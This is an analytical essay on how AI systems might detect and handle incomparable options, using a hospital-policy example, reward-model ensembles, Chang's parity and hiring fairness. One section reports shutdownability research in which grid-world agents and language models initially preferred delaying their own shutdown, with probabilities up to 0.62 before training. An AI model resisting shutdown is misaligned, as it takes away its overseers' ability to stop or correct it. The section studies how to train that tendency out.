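A person is indifferent if r is below some threshold, which means little is at stake. A person is conflicted if r is above the threshold but k is small compared with r, which means strong reasons nearly cancel. Otherwise the person has a preference.

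To apply this to the hospital, we divide its scores by ten, weight the two values equally and set both thresholds at 0.25. For A and B, r is 0.40 and k is 0, so the board is conflicted. For A+ and B, r is 0.41 and k is 0.01, so the board is still conflicted, as the small-improvement test requires. But for A+ and A, r is 0.01, so the model classifies the board as indifferent even though A+ is better. A designer who cares about small improvements would need a much lower threshold for r.

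Flanigan and Si then used simulations to measure the losses caused by forced answers. Each simulated person had five priorities, and the learned rule chose among five candidates for a scarce resource. The rule was learned from answers to pairwise questions, on the assumption that people resolve hard cases with ordinary random noise, but the simulated people used one of three other methods. The losses below are shares of the range between the best and worst available choices, averaged over 40 sets of priority weights.

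| How the person settled hard cases | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that clearly favoured one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers therefore did little harm in typical decisions but could do a lot of harm in unusual ones. They also distorted the estimated weights by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, which matters if someone reads the weights as a statement of what the person values.

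Learning improved sharply when people could say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had an error of 0.014 in its weights after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. A learner that forced people to choose had an error of 0.16, even when they resolved hard cases exactly as it assumed. A learner that threw away the undecided cases had an error of 0.34. The reports help because "undecided" can mean that the reasons nearly balance, which narrows down the weights more than knowing which side is stronger.

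One general "undecided" answer worked almost as well as separate answers for conflict and indifference. In this model, a learner that knows the weights and thresholds can calculate r and work out whether a person is conflicted or indifferent. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their simulated people reported indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people might choose "undecided" to avoid thinking.

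Training methods can handle these answers. Liu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a choice model that allows ties and, according to Flanigan and Si, found that ignoring ties makes learning worse. *DPO Unchained* (2025) extends the theory behind a common method of training on preferences to cover users who decline to choose.

### Wang's identification problem

Better data will not help if the system cannot represent a gap. Wang calls this the identification problem and argues that three standard tools fail to solve it.

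Engineers often combine objectives in a weighted sum. A self-driving car, for instance, may give each path weighted penalties based on safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then pick the path with the lowest total. Every path gets a number, so the ranking has no gaps. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a considered ethical judgement about risk.

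Alternatively, engineers can keep the objectives separate and discard only the dominated options, which leaves a set called the Pareto front. Two options on the front may be incomparable or equal, or one may be better. Wang gives an example of why the front can't be used to distinguish a gap from a tie. A shopper might be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or might find the two bundles incomparable. Neither bundle dominates the other in either case, so both are on the front.

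A third idea is to look for hesitation in the system's output. Entropy measures how evenly a system spreads its probability over the options:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 90 to 10 has about 0.47 bits. But the entropy of an even split is 1 bit whether the system splits its choices because the options are equal, because they are incomparable, or because it knows nothing about either.

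Wang argues that training a language model on several goals at once doesn't solve the problem either, because developers settle the trade-offs during training, when they build the reward model.

### An ensemble of weightings

Wang proposes replacing the single weighted sum with several reward models that use the same objectives but weight them differently. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury. If all the models rate one option higher, the system ranks it higher. If they all rate the options equal, the system treats them as tied. If the models conflict, the system reports a gap. Most ensembles in machine learning instead average their members or take a majority vote.

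Wang gives no numerical example of this concept, but we can build one for the hospital with three models. Their weights on lives and health are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with the rest on consent.

| Policy | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| A+ | 6.08 | 6.60 | 7.12 |
| B | 6.80 | 6.50 | 6.20 |
| B− | 2.86 | 2.55 | 2.24 |

The ensemble passes the small-improvement test:

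1. The first model ranks B above A and the third ranks A above B, so A and B form a gap.
2. All three models rank A+ above A, so A+ is better.
3. The first model still ranks B above A+ and the other two rank A+ above B, so A+ and B also form a gap.

The middle model alone would have failed the test, because it scores A and B equally and then ranks A+ above B because of the earlier discharge. The ensemble also handles B− correctly, since every model ranks it below A. A large enough improvement closes the gap. If A's consent score rose from 4 to 5.4, all three models would rank A above B.

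These results depend on the range of weights. With weights of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, all three models rank A+ above B, so a slightly earlier discharge is again enough to decide between the policies. With weights from 0 to 1, a model that counts only consent ranks B− above A, so the ensemble outputs a gap between a good policy and a terrible one.

Wang says that the weights should reflect the permissible trade-offs. Someone has to judge which trade-offs those are, because the models' scores can't determine the right range. For the hospital, that could be the ethics board, a public consultation or, by default, the engineers. Leaving it to the engineers would repeat the practice Wang criticises in self-driving cars, except that they would choose a range instead of a single weight.

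Reports of indecision could supply some of the evidence. Flanigan and Si's conflict test is equivalent to an ensemble of weightings. Setting aside cases where little is at stake, a threshold of 0.25 means that a person has a preference only if the same option stays ahead however we raise or lower each weight by up to a quarter. For someone who weights lives and consent equally, the weight on lives then ranges from 0.375 to 0.625. In the simulations, a learner that had to estimate both the thresholds and the weights learned almost as fast as one that already knew the thresholds. An ethics board could report where it feels torn, and a learner could infer a range of weightings from those reports. But the weightings between which people feel torn may not be the rationally permissible ones, and board members may have different ranges.

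Ties are harder for the ensemble to recognise than gaps. With two values and at least two different weightings, two policies tie in every model only if they have the same score on both values. The shopper who is indifferent between two bundles of fruit would appear to face a gap, unless all the models used that shopper's exchange rate between apples and oranges. Learned scores are also never exact, so engineers would have to treat small differences as ties. If they ignored differences of up to 0.15, the ensemble would no longer rank A+ above A.

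Disagreement between models can also come from ignorance. Suppose policy D scores 6 on consent, but nobody knows whether it scores 9 or 4 on lives. All three models rank D above B if it scores 9, and B above D if it scores 4. This disagreement is about the facts, and a clinical trial could resolve it. With A and B, the models disagree even when the facts are fixed. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, engineers have to vary the facts and the weights separately. Training several reward models from scratch doesn't allow this, because the models will differ in both.

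This procedure can't distinguish a gap from uncertainty about which weighting is correct. Robust optimisation, an established method for making decisions that hold up across a range of weights, assumes that one weighting is correct but unknown. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from it because the ensemble assumes that no single weighting is correct. Both can produce the same scores, so the choice between them has to be made on ethical grounds.

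### Training an agent to lack a preference

Another research programme trains gaps into an agent's choices. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown.

The experiments use small grid worlds. In a typical one, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary reward function would teach it to press the button every time. The researchers instead put the agent through the same world many times and reward it on each run as follows:

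reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- c is the value of the coin it collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length.
- i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of possible lengths.
- a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length.
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

The fraction c/m removes the advantage of a longer run, since the best short run scores 2/2 and the best long run scores 4/4. The other factor penalises repetition. If the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row, an eleventh long run earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a short run earns 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length with probability 1/2 and then collect the best coin available. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable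 agents via stochastic choice*, proved this for any series of more than one run and tested it on simple agents, each trained in a single grid world.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that a reward function leaves no gaps, because that argument concerned a function that gives each outcome a fixed number. Here the reward for a long run depends on the agent's earlier choices, so the numbers rank ways of choosing over a whole series and don't rank the two lengths.

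In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 976 grid worlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, so with two lengths it reaches 1 when the split is even. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. With two standard learning algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, while agents trained on ordinary rewards scored 0. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the agents trained on ordinary rewards.

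The updated version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports the newest results, from two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training question offered a better and a worse short run and a better and a worse long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 0.995 and Llama gave them 0.789. After training, on 500 questions about new kinds of task, these probabilities were 0.487 and 0.502. Both models almost never chose the worse of two runs of the same length.

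An even split could still mean that the models treat the two lengths as equally good. Cullen and colleagues' experiments with a smaller Llama model provide some evidence against this. In 1,000 test questions, the long run always earned between 1 and 25 points more, yet the model chose the short run 564 times and the long run 436. If the model had treated the short run as exactly equal to a long run that earned 1 point more, it should have clearly preferred a long run that earned 25 points more.

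In a harder test, the newer models faced gambles, which their training had not included. For example, suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run worth 10 points or a long run worth 20. It can change this to a 10 per cent chance of a short run worth 9 and a 90 per cent chance of a long run worth 19. The change raises the expected score from 15 to 18 but lowers the score for each length of run. Thornley proves that an agent with the intended gaps will refuse such changes if it also meets certain other conditions. The gaps alone would not be enough, because some completions of the agent's preferences value long runs so highly that the change is an improvement.

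| Result on 500 gambles | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Training roughly halved the probability, but the theory predicts zero. In control questions where delaying shutdown improved the score for each length, Qwen favoured delaying it, as it should. Llama became reluctant to do so, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general.

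The method works because engineers know in advance which pairs should be gaps and can easily observe how long a run lasts. Moral gaps are harder to list. To train a hospital adviser this way, someone would first have to decide that A+ and B are incomparable and that A and B− are comparable. The training also rewards random choice, so it doesn't teach a system to recognise a new gap or tell anyone about it.

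### Testing language models for gaps

Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing at random, which makes it easy to measure. But as Wang's point about entropy shows, researchers can't identify a gap from random choice alone. To find out whether an ordinary language model has gaps, they need to separate gaps from noise.

Studies of language models' choices often start from a complete ranking. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's choices with a utility function and a rule that makes higher-valued actions more likely. It also allows for a tendency to repeat the previous action. A precision parameter measures how closely the choices follow the values, but it doesn't separate the possible reasons for departing from them. If a language model had gaps in its ranking, they could show up as low precision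 in an analysis like this.

Three comparisons would reveal more. Suppose a language model picks A+ over A 95 per cent of the time and picks A over B half the time. If it has a single utility function and the same precision throughout, it should also pick A+ over B 95 per cent of the time. If it picks A+ over B only 52 per cent of the time, at least one of these assumptions is false.

This result would still not prove that a gap exists. The model might have a complete ranking but make noisier choices between A+ and B than between A+ and A, because policies that differ on several values are harder to compare. In Benavoli and colleagues' formula, noise also grows when two utilities conflict. Researchers could give the model more facts and more time to reason, which should reduce noise caused by ignorance or hurried reasoning but leave a gap in place. However, an even split that persists could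 also mean that the model still lacks a fact it needs.

Wang doubts that any behavioural test can identify incommensurability. Someone who books a holiday in Lisbon rather than Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily between two incomparable cities, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking it over. Wang argues that incommensurability is a matter of conceptual and normative reflection, so choices alone can't clearly distinguish it from equality or uncertainty. Reviewing studies of language models' economic decisions and moral dilemmas, Wang concludes that none shows a model identifying options as incommensurable. The economic studies assume that every pair of options is comparable, and the studies of dilemmas test for conflicts between principles, which can occur without a gap.

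Wang also questions whether a language model that calls a choice hard is facing a choice. It may be predicting what a person would say, without weighing the options itself. An accurate prediction might be enough for an adviser, and Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to make one from labelled examples. But few people know the difference between "incomparable", "equal" and "I'm not sure", so most annotators' labels would be unreliable. Labels from a few trained experts might be more consistent but would not represent the public.

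However, annotators can take the small-improvement test without knowing the concept of incomparability. Someone who says that A+ is better than A, but that B is neither better nor worse than either, has ruled out a tie. These answers could still reflect ignorance, so a designer would need to ask whether further information could change them.

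## Choosing among the actions that remain

A system that has found a gap between A+ and B can reject A, but it still has to recommend one of the two remaining policies. Its next step depends on why it can't rank them. If the hospital doesn't know which is better, it should look for evidence. If the word "better" is vague, studying the policies more closely won't help.

### If the gap is ignorance

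The simplest explanation is that one policy is better, or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Philosophers call this view epistemicism, and *Parity versus Ignorance* defends a version in which we can never find out.

If the hospital can gather more evidence, it should weigh the likely benefit against the resources required. Policy D scores 6 on consent and either 9 or 4 on lives. If the two values have equal weight and each score on lives is equally likely, D is worth either 7.5 or 5, which averages 6.25, and B is worth 6.5.

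- Without a trial, the hospital adopts B and gets 6.5.
- With a trial, it adopts D if D turns out well and B otherwise, which gives ½ × 7.5 + ½ × 6.5 = 7.

The trial is therefore worth running if it costs less than half a point, including any harm to patients from the delay.

If no more evidence is available, the hospital can still maximise expected value. If it estimates that A and B have equal expected value, then A+ has higher expected value than B, and the hospital should adopt A+. Someone who thinks we may choose freely between A and B, and also between A+ and B, must reject either this explanation or the method of maximising expected value.

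In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang compares a choice under uncertainty to a choice between two black boxes and says that we may flip a coin. This is true only if the boxes have the same expected value.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues that ignorance doesn't explain all hard choices. She asks us to taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and decide which tastes better to us now. We may find that neither does, even after we improve the pie with whipped cream. Yet we seem to have all the relevant information, because we are the authority on what tastes good to us. The same could be true of a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

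An epistemicist can reply that knowing how two desserts taste is different from knowing how the tastes compare. The example is also less persuasive for ethics, because a hospital's board has no special authority over which policy is right.

Chang's second argument for such cases is that we need only "practical certainty" to act, and how confident we must be depends on what is at stake. You can keep walking to work if you are fairly sure you switched off the kitchen lights, but you would need to be far surer that you hadn't left a baby in the car. Chang thinks we can sometimes be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal. By the same standard, a hospital would need to be very confident before it stopped looking for evidence when lives are at stake.

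### If "better" is vague

John Broome thinks that apparent gaps in a ranking come from vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, describe his example of comparing Stonehenge with a line of churches, ordered from most to least impressive. Some churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and some are less. For those in between, it is indeterminate whether the church or Stonehenge is more impressive.

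Broome's argument starts from the blurred edges of this zone. We can apply it to the line of ever-better versions of policy A:

1. Suppose the versions in the middle are strictly incomparable with B. It is then false that they are better than B, and false that B is better.
2. If the zone has a blurred upper edge, some version there is a borderline case. It is false that B is better than this version, but indeterminate whether this version is better than B.
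3. If it is false that B is better than this version, but not false that this version is better than B, then this version is better.
4. The version at the edge is therefore better than B, so it isn't a borderline case after all.

It follows that a zone of strict incomparability can't have blurred edges. Since the edges do seem blurred, Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague. He supports step 3 by imagining that we have to award a prize to the better of two candidates, and argues that it would be wrong to give it to the one that is definitely not better. Critics such as Erik Carlson reject this step, because a reason to award the prize to one candidate doesn't prove that candidate is better.

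If Broome is right, there is no hidden fact about A+ and B for the hospital to discover. It can settle the matter by making "better" more precise, as a law makes "adult" precise by setting an age. Chang agrees that we may do this arbitrarily when a concept is vague. But the hospital must still rank A+ above A, and if it changes the definition between decisions, it can move from A+ to B and then to A.

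Chang objects that if hard choices were cases of vagueness, they would be too easy, because we could resolve them in any way we liked. This doesn't seem decisive. Even if everyone agrees that "child" is vague, a legislature can find it very hard to set the age of criminal responsibility, because the choice has serious consequences.

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further in *The Case for Comparability*. They argue that if a comparative in ordinary language applies to two things, those things can always be compared. Without this principle, they say, we can't explain why some inferences seem plainly valid. For example, if B is not as good as A, we would normally infer that A is better than B, but that doesn't follow if the two can be incomparable.

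Their view rules out gaps in the ranking, but not doubt or vagueness about what the ranking is. A designer who accepts it could still keep several complete rankings in the system and treat conflicts between them as unsettled. Someone who rejects the view can reply that facts about the word "better" don't show whether our moral reasons always favour one side or balance exactly.

### If the options can't be compared

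Joseph Raz holds that some options are incomparable and that we can still choose rationally between them. *Hard Choices* discusses his example of a pear and a banana. Raz thinks that wanting something is not a reason to have it, so wanting the pear doesn't make it better. But when your reasons don't rank the fruits, your desire can make it rational to take the pear.

Chang replies with a dilemma. If your desire was relevant from the start, we have already taken it into account, and using it again counts it twice. If it wasn't relevant, using it now changes the question from which fruit is better to which fruit you want.

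Raz can accept the second part. We use a tie-break to answer a new question after the original one has turned out to have no answer. We do the same when we toss a coin between equal options, since nobody thinks landing heads makes an option better.

Chang also argues that each relation between options has its own fitting response. We choose the better option and pick arbitrarily between equals. If two options are incomparable, we can't use reason to determine how they relate, so Chang thinks we can only "plump" for one. She compares this to Sartre's account of a student who must join the Free French or stay with his mother. On that account, no reasons exist before the choice, so the student doesn't choose as a rational agent.

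This argument is about what counts as rational agency, and it doesn't give the hospital a reason to avoid either A+ or B. Sen's idea of maximising permits both, whether or not we call the final step rational. Raz's solution is harder to apply to a machine, because someone would have to decide whose desires should settle the choice. For a single patient, the patient's own wishes seem the natural answer, but the hospital's patients are unconscious.

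### If the options are on a par

Chang's own explanation is parity. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. If they were equal, there would be no difference, and if one were better, the difference would favour it. Chang says parity can arise when options are very different in kind but "in the same neighbourhood" of value overall. For example, a teacher might give a B both to an original but underdeveloped essay and to a well-written one with no new ideas.

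On this view, when we face a hard choice, we can commit to an option rather than just pick one. Chang distinguishes reasons that come from facts outside us from reasons that we create by committing ourselves. If law and philosophy are on a par as careers, you can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That gives you a new reason, and you may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else might commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer.

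You can also "drift" into a career because it is safe or pleases your parents, without committing to any feature of it. Chang considers this rational too, but thinks you miss an opportunity to shape who you are.

Chang says it is never intrinsically permissible to toss a coin between options on a par, meaning that how the options relate to each other never justifies the toss. An outside consideration, such as saving time, could still justify it. The claim therefore doesn't forbid a self-driving car from choosing at random when it has half a second to act.

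Wang rejects even this weaker claim. To Wang, tossing a coin seems wrong for Sartre's student but entirely appropriate for someone choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Both choices can pass the small-improvement test, so the difference seems to come from how much is at stake.

Chang's view that people may drift into an option also makes the ban on deciding by coin flip harder to defend. If you may become a lawyer because it is the easiest path, it isn't clear why you can't become one because a coin landed heads. Chang couldn't separate the two cases by saying that a drifter chooses the option intentionally, because someone who decides to follow a coin does too.

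### Picking, drawing lots and keeping the status quo

All these accounts allow a tie-break, except where expected value settles the choice. The simplest is to pick any acceptable option. This requires only that the set of acceptable options be correct, but picks that seem arbitrary may follow a pattern. For example, a program that takes the first acceptable policy on its list will always favour policies the programmer listed earlier.

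A lottery avoids that pattern and can be fair when people have competing claims. If two patients need one organ and neither claim is stronger, drawing lots gives each a chance. The case for a lottery between A+ and B is weaker because that lottery would choose one policy for everybody.

Someone also has to set the odds. Suppose the hospital adds a second version of A+ that differs only in the colour of the forms. If each policy gets an equal chance, B's chance falls from one half to one third. The hospital could prevent this by grouping similar policies, but it would then have to decide which differences matter.

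A lottery can also select a bad action if the set it draws from contains one. If a system drew lots between A+ and B− because neither dominates the other, it would choose B− half the time, although B− lets thousands more patients die.

Wang raises a different concern, that randomising breaks the causal link between a system's internal states and its actions. If we ever want to hold AI systems accountable for their choices, this would partly excuse them. However, the people who approved the randomisation would still be accountable, and Wang notes that most philosophers seem sceptical about holding the system itself accountable.

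Keeping the status quo avoids the burden of switching and makes the system predictable. A hospital that already follows B can keep it, but one that follows A should move to A+. However, two hospitals with the same evidence and values can end up with different policies only because they started with different ones. The rule also doesn't apply when a hospital has no existing policy.

Doing nothing is not a neutral default either. When a patient is unconscious, policy B requires waiting to reach a relative, so a system that withholds treatment whenever it is unsure follows B by default.

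### Taking the more reversible action

A cautious designer might tell the system to prefer whichever action is easier to undo. This makes most sense when the gap comes from ignorance. Suppose the hospital can't run a trial of D but can adopt it for a month and then switch to B if the results are bad. If the month would show how well D works, the hospital can adopt D even though D has the lower expected score. If D were permanent, B would be the better choice.

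Reversibility matters less if A+ and B are incomparable even with all the facts known, because no further facts could show the hospital that one policy is better. Being able to change policy may still help if the board members' own values change, or if they adopt a policy and find that they can't support it.

The rule also needs a way to compare different kinds of permanence. The hospital can reverse either policy for future patients, but it can't bring back a patient who died while staff were looking for a relative, or undo a treatment that a patient would have refused. Someone who says that death is the more irreversible of the two may mean that it is worse, which would be a moral judgement about the trade-off that the board couldn't settle.

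### Asking a person

Chang proposes that machines recognise hard choices and bring people in at that point. People are already "in the loop" in other ways, such as approving an attack before a weapon fires or being able to cancel a machine's decision. A machine that is unsure of its goal can also observe people to learn what they want. Chang's proposal differs because the person creates a reason by committing to one of the options, rather than supplying information about an existing preference. Chang thinks a machine can't create that reason for us.

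In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer objects that a system without this ability would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang answers with the example of parents who choose your career, your spouse and your city. None of their choices need be bad, but if you always follow them, you become the person they want you to be. This is a reason to want a say in your own hard choices. It applies less clearly to a hospital's policy, where one group decides for another.

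The practical difficulty is the number of questions. As an illustration, suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and flags 2 per cent of them, and that each takes a person five minutes to review:

- 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 flagged decisions
- 20,000 × 5 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours of review a day

That would occupy about 208 reviewers for eight hours every day. If the system flagged only 0.2 per cent, about 21 would be enough. The share flagged depends partly on the range of weightings the designer allows, since a wider range produces more gaps. A designer short of reviewers would therefore be tempted to narrow the range, which hides the hard choices without settling them.

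Wang adds that some decisions can't wait. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat the purpose of self-driving and could cause accidents. Wang expects similar problems in financial trading, healthcare and military uses, and suggests concentrating on systems that make fewer and slower decisions.

We can avoid much of this by asking about rules instead of cases. If the hospital's board chooses between A+ and B once, the system can apply that choice to every patient. Similarly, in Wang's organ-allocation example, policymakers choose a rule that then ranks the candidates whenever a liver becomes available. But the board has to anticipate which cases will arise.

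Adding a person also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human without considering how the two will work together. A tired reviewer with five minutes per case may approve whichever option appears first, which would be another arbitrary pick but would look like a considered judgement.

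### The Parity Model project

Chang is now working with engineers on a system of this kind. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project to build tools for identifying hard choices and responding to them. Chang leads the project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine. A British government programme on systemic AI safety funds the work, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists it among its funded projects.

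The main example is recruitment. An ordinary program can score applicants against an employer's criteria. When two applicants are on a par, the new system would flag the choice for the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values matter most for this job, and that decision would settle the case and change how the algorithm works afterwards.

Suppose the committee chooses an original researcher over a reliable one. If the system records this choice as evidence that originality is always more important, it will stop flagging similar choices, and a decision about one job will become a general rule. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, points out that a commitment and a preference look the same to an observer. Someone who commits to tennis over football will choose tennis next time too. The system would therefore need a separate record of which choices the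 committee treated as commitments and how widely it meant them to apply.

The team is also making a prototype app for personal decisions. A user describes a choice, and the app assesses whether it is hard, explains the values involved and asks what the user might commit to. Villiger thinks a language model can help people commit without deciding for them. It might prompt someone choosing between medicine and philosophy to realise that they want to be responsible for other people's wellbeing. Or the person might find a reason in the model's text and adopt it. In Villiger's view, that reason becomes the person's own only if they recognise and endorse it, so just following the model's advice would not be a commitment.

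Oxford's Faculty of Law describes the project as a one-year effort that uses simplified "toy" models and is meant to encourage further research. The project doesn't appear to have published any results, so we can't yet tell whether such a system can find cases of parity reliably, how often it would interrupt people, or whether it would help committees make better decisions.

### Goodman's limit on delegation

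Bryce Goodman, a philosopher whose work Chang cites, makes a stronger claim in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), arguing that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that we should not let it try.

The main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to treat women and men fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and many conflict. To see why, suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 100 interviews, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men are suitable. Suppose also that the algorithm identifies the suitable applicants perfectly.

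| Definition of fairness | Women interviewed | Men interviewed | Suitable women interviewed | Suitable men interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable women and suitable men have the same chance | 60 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| All women and all men have the same chance | 50 | 50 | 83% | 100% |

Under the second definition, ten unsuitable men get interviews that would otherwise go to suitable women. Goodman also cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three common fairness conditions generally cannot all hold, even approximately.

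Goodman concludes that some definitions are on a par and that people must commit to one before a system can apply it. This is a sensible division of labour, but the conflict doesn't by itself establish parity, because two definitions can be incompatible even though one is clearly better for the purpose. In the example, many people would prefer the first definition, though they might prefer the second if they suspected that the test of suitability was biased against men. To show parity, Goodman would need something like the small-improvement test.

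Goodman argues that AI cannot resolve such choices because machine learning relies on a single objective function, which leaves no room for gaps in the ranking. But a system with several weightings, like Wang's ensemble, could detect a gap and select an option by lottery. Whether this resolves the choice depends on what "resolve" means. The lottery doesn't count if resolving a choice means committing to a value as a rational agent does.

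Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise argue that robots lack the normative powers that Chang's solution requires. They also doubt that designers or users could exercise these powers on behalf of a robot that acts on its own, because nobody is well placed to make commitments in advance for every hard case it might face.

Goodman's claim that AI *should not* resolve these choices is about who ought to decide what matters to us, so it could be true even if machines became capable of commitment. But it gives no guidance where waiting for a person would cause serious harm. It also doesn't follow that whoever decides has the right to. When a hospital board commits to respecting consent, the commitment creates a reason for the board, but the patients may have made no such commitment. The board's authority would have to come from law, fair procedure or public consultation.

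### Wang's resolution problem

Wang's "resolution problem" is whether a machine could commit to a value itself, which is different from merely getting an option selected. A system that faces a gap has no preference, so to resolve the choice it must come to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning any new facts. If Sartre's student does this and decides to fight, he changes what he cares about and so who he is.

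Wang says that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in this way. Some systems modify their own reward functions to a limited extent, but people designed the procedure that makes the changes, and it serves those people's purposes. Wang presents this as a judgement about current technology, not a proof that an AI agent could never change its objectives this way.

People's values also come from processes they didn't choose, such as evolution and upbringing. Wang answers that those processes usually don't serve the purposes or authority of some higher being, whereas a training method serves its designers. The two cases do differ in who is in control, but that doesn't obviously show that the machine's new preference is any less its own.

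Even if we could build such a machine, building one might be unwise. A system that can change its objectives might change them in ways we don't want, and its decisions would become harder to explain. We may also think that people should make some trade-offs themselves, however capable machines become. Wang notes that to resolve a hard choice, an agent needs to adjust its objectives only within limits, which is much less than full autonomy, but doubts that those limits would be easy to draw.

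Wang sees a reason to take the risk only where a person can't decide in time and an arbitrary pick would be wrong. Such cases may be rare. If A+ and B are both acceptable and a patient will die without a quick decision, a rule the board chose in advance seems better than flipping a coin or letting the machine rewrite its own values. Following the rule wouldn't give the machine a preference of its own, but it doesn't need one to act in time.

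### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies already publish rules for contested moral questions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that tells Claude to approach ethics without a fixed framework and to hold calibrated uncertainty across different views. On divisive political and social questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion. In a conversation, this default is closest to asking a person to choose, because the user gets the arguments and makes the decision.

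The constitution takes a different approach to long tasks that Claude does on its own, where stopping for an answer can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude keep working while finding a way to ask a person, or making choices that are clear and reversible. It advises special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the lost time. It also sets a strong default towards conventional behaviour, which resembles keeping the status quo.

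The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the company's models to take an objective point of view. When a topic has several significant perspectives, the model should describe them fairly, without false balance, and should not steer the user towards its own agenda. This also leaves the choice to the user. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the inconvenience of asking a question against the consequences of guessing wrong.

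Both sets of rules apply mainly where people disagree, which is a poor guide to where the gaps are. People can disagree fiercely even when one side has much better reasons. A hospital may also face a gap between A+ and B that nobody has debated in public, and a rule about controversial topics might not apply to it.

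## The same tie-break repeated across millions of decisions

When thousands of hospitals use the same AI system, its tie-break between A+ and B affects all of them, whereas a rule written by one hospital's board affects only that hospital. Either choice may be acceptable in each case, but making the same choice everywhere can cause harm that making it once would not.

Suppose Maya applies to ten employers, and it is equally permissible for each of them to accept or reject her. If each employer flips its own coin, the chance that all ten reject her is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If all ten instead use the same screening software, which settles such cases by an arbitrary rule that is equally likely to accept or reject her, that chance rises to 1 in 2.

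On average, five employers reject Maya in both cases, but the rejections are spread differently across applicants. With coin flips, we would expect one of 1,024 applicants like her to get no offers and 252 to get exactly five. A shared rule based on some irrelevant feature might give 512 applicants ten offers each and the other 512 none. No employer could notice this pattern from its own records, because each accepts about half of these applicants either way.

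Even a sensible tie-break rule can do harm when everyone uses it. A hiring committee may be unable to rank an original researcher against a reliable one, and it may reasonably choose either. But if every laboratory's software picks the reliable one, original researchers will struggle to find work, and the field may lose original research even though no single laboratory chose that outcome.

### Creel and Hellman on systematic exclusion

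The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when they systematically shut people out of important opportunities. On their account, an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody.

They first define a selection method as arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, rather than when it follows no rule, since software always follows one. For example, a lender's program might reject every graduate of one college because the few in its training data happened to default. The lender loses good customers, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. A rejected graduate could still have a complaint on other grounds, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the criteria.

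If many lenders use the same program, the graduate can't just go to another one. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of much of an important area of life, such as work or credit, requires a justification. An arbitrary program has none, because it doesn't even serve the lenders. An accurate program raises their profits, but that may not be enough to justify severe exclusion. Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the pattern of exclusion rather than remove arbitrary features one at a time.

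The argument needs a small change to cover gaps, because Creel and Hellman's arbitrary program makes mistakes and an employer that rejects Maya does not. Still, the employer had no more reason to reject her than to accept her, so her qualifications can't justify shutting her out of all ten jobs. Employers also lose less by breaking up the pattern here, since any that accepted Maya instead would not end up with a worse applicant by their own standards.

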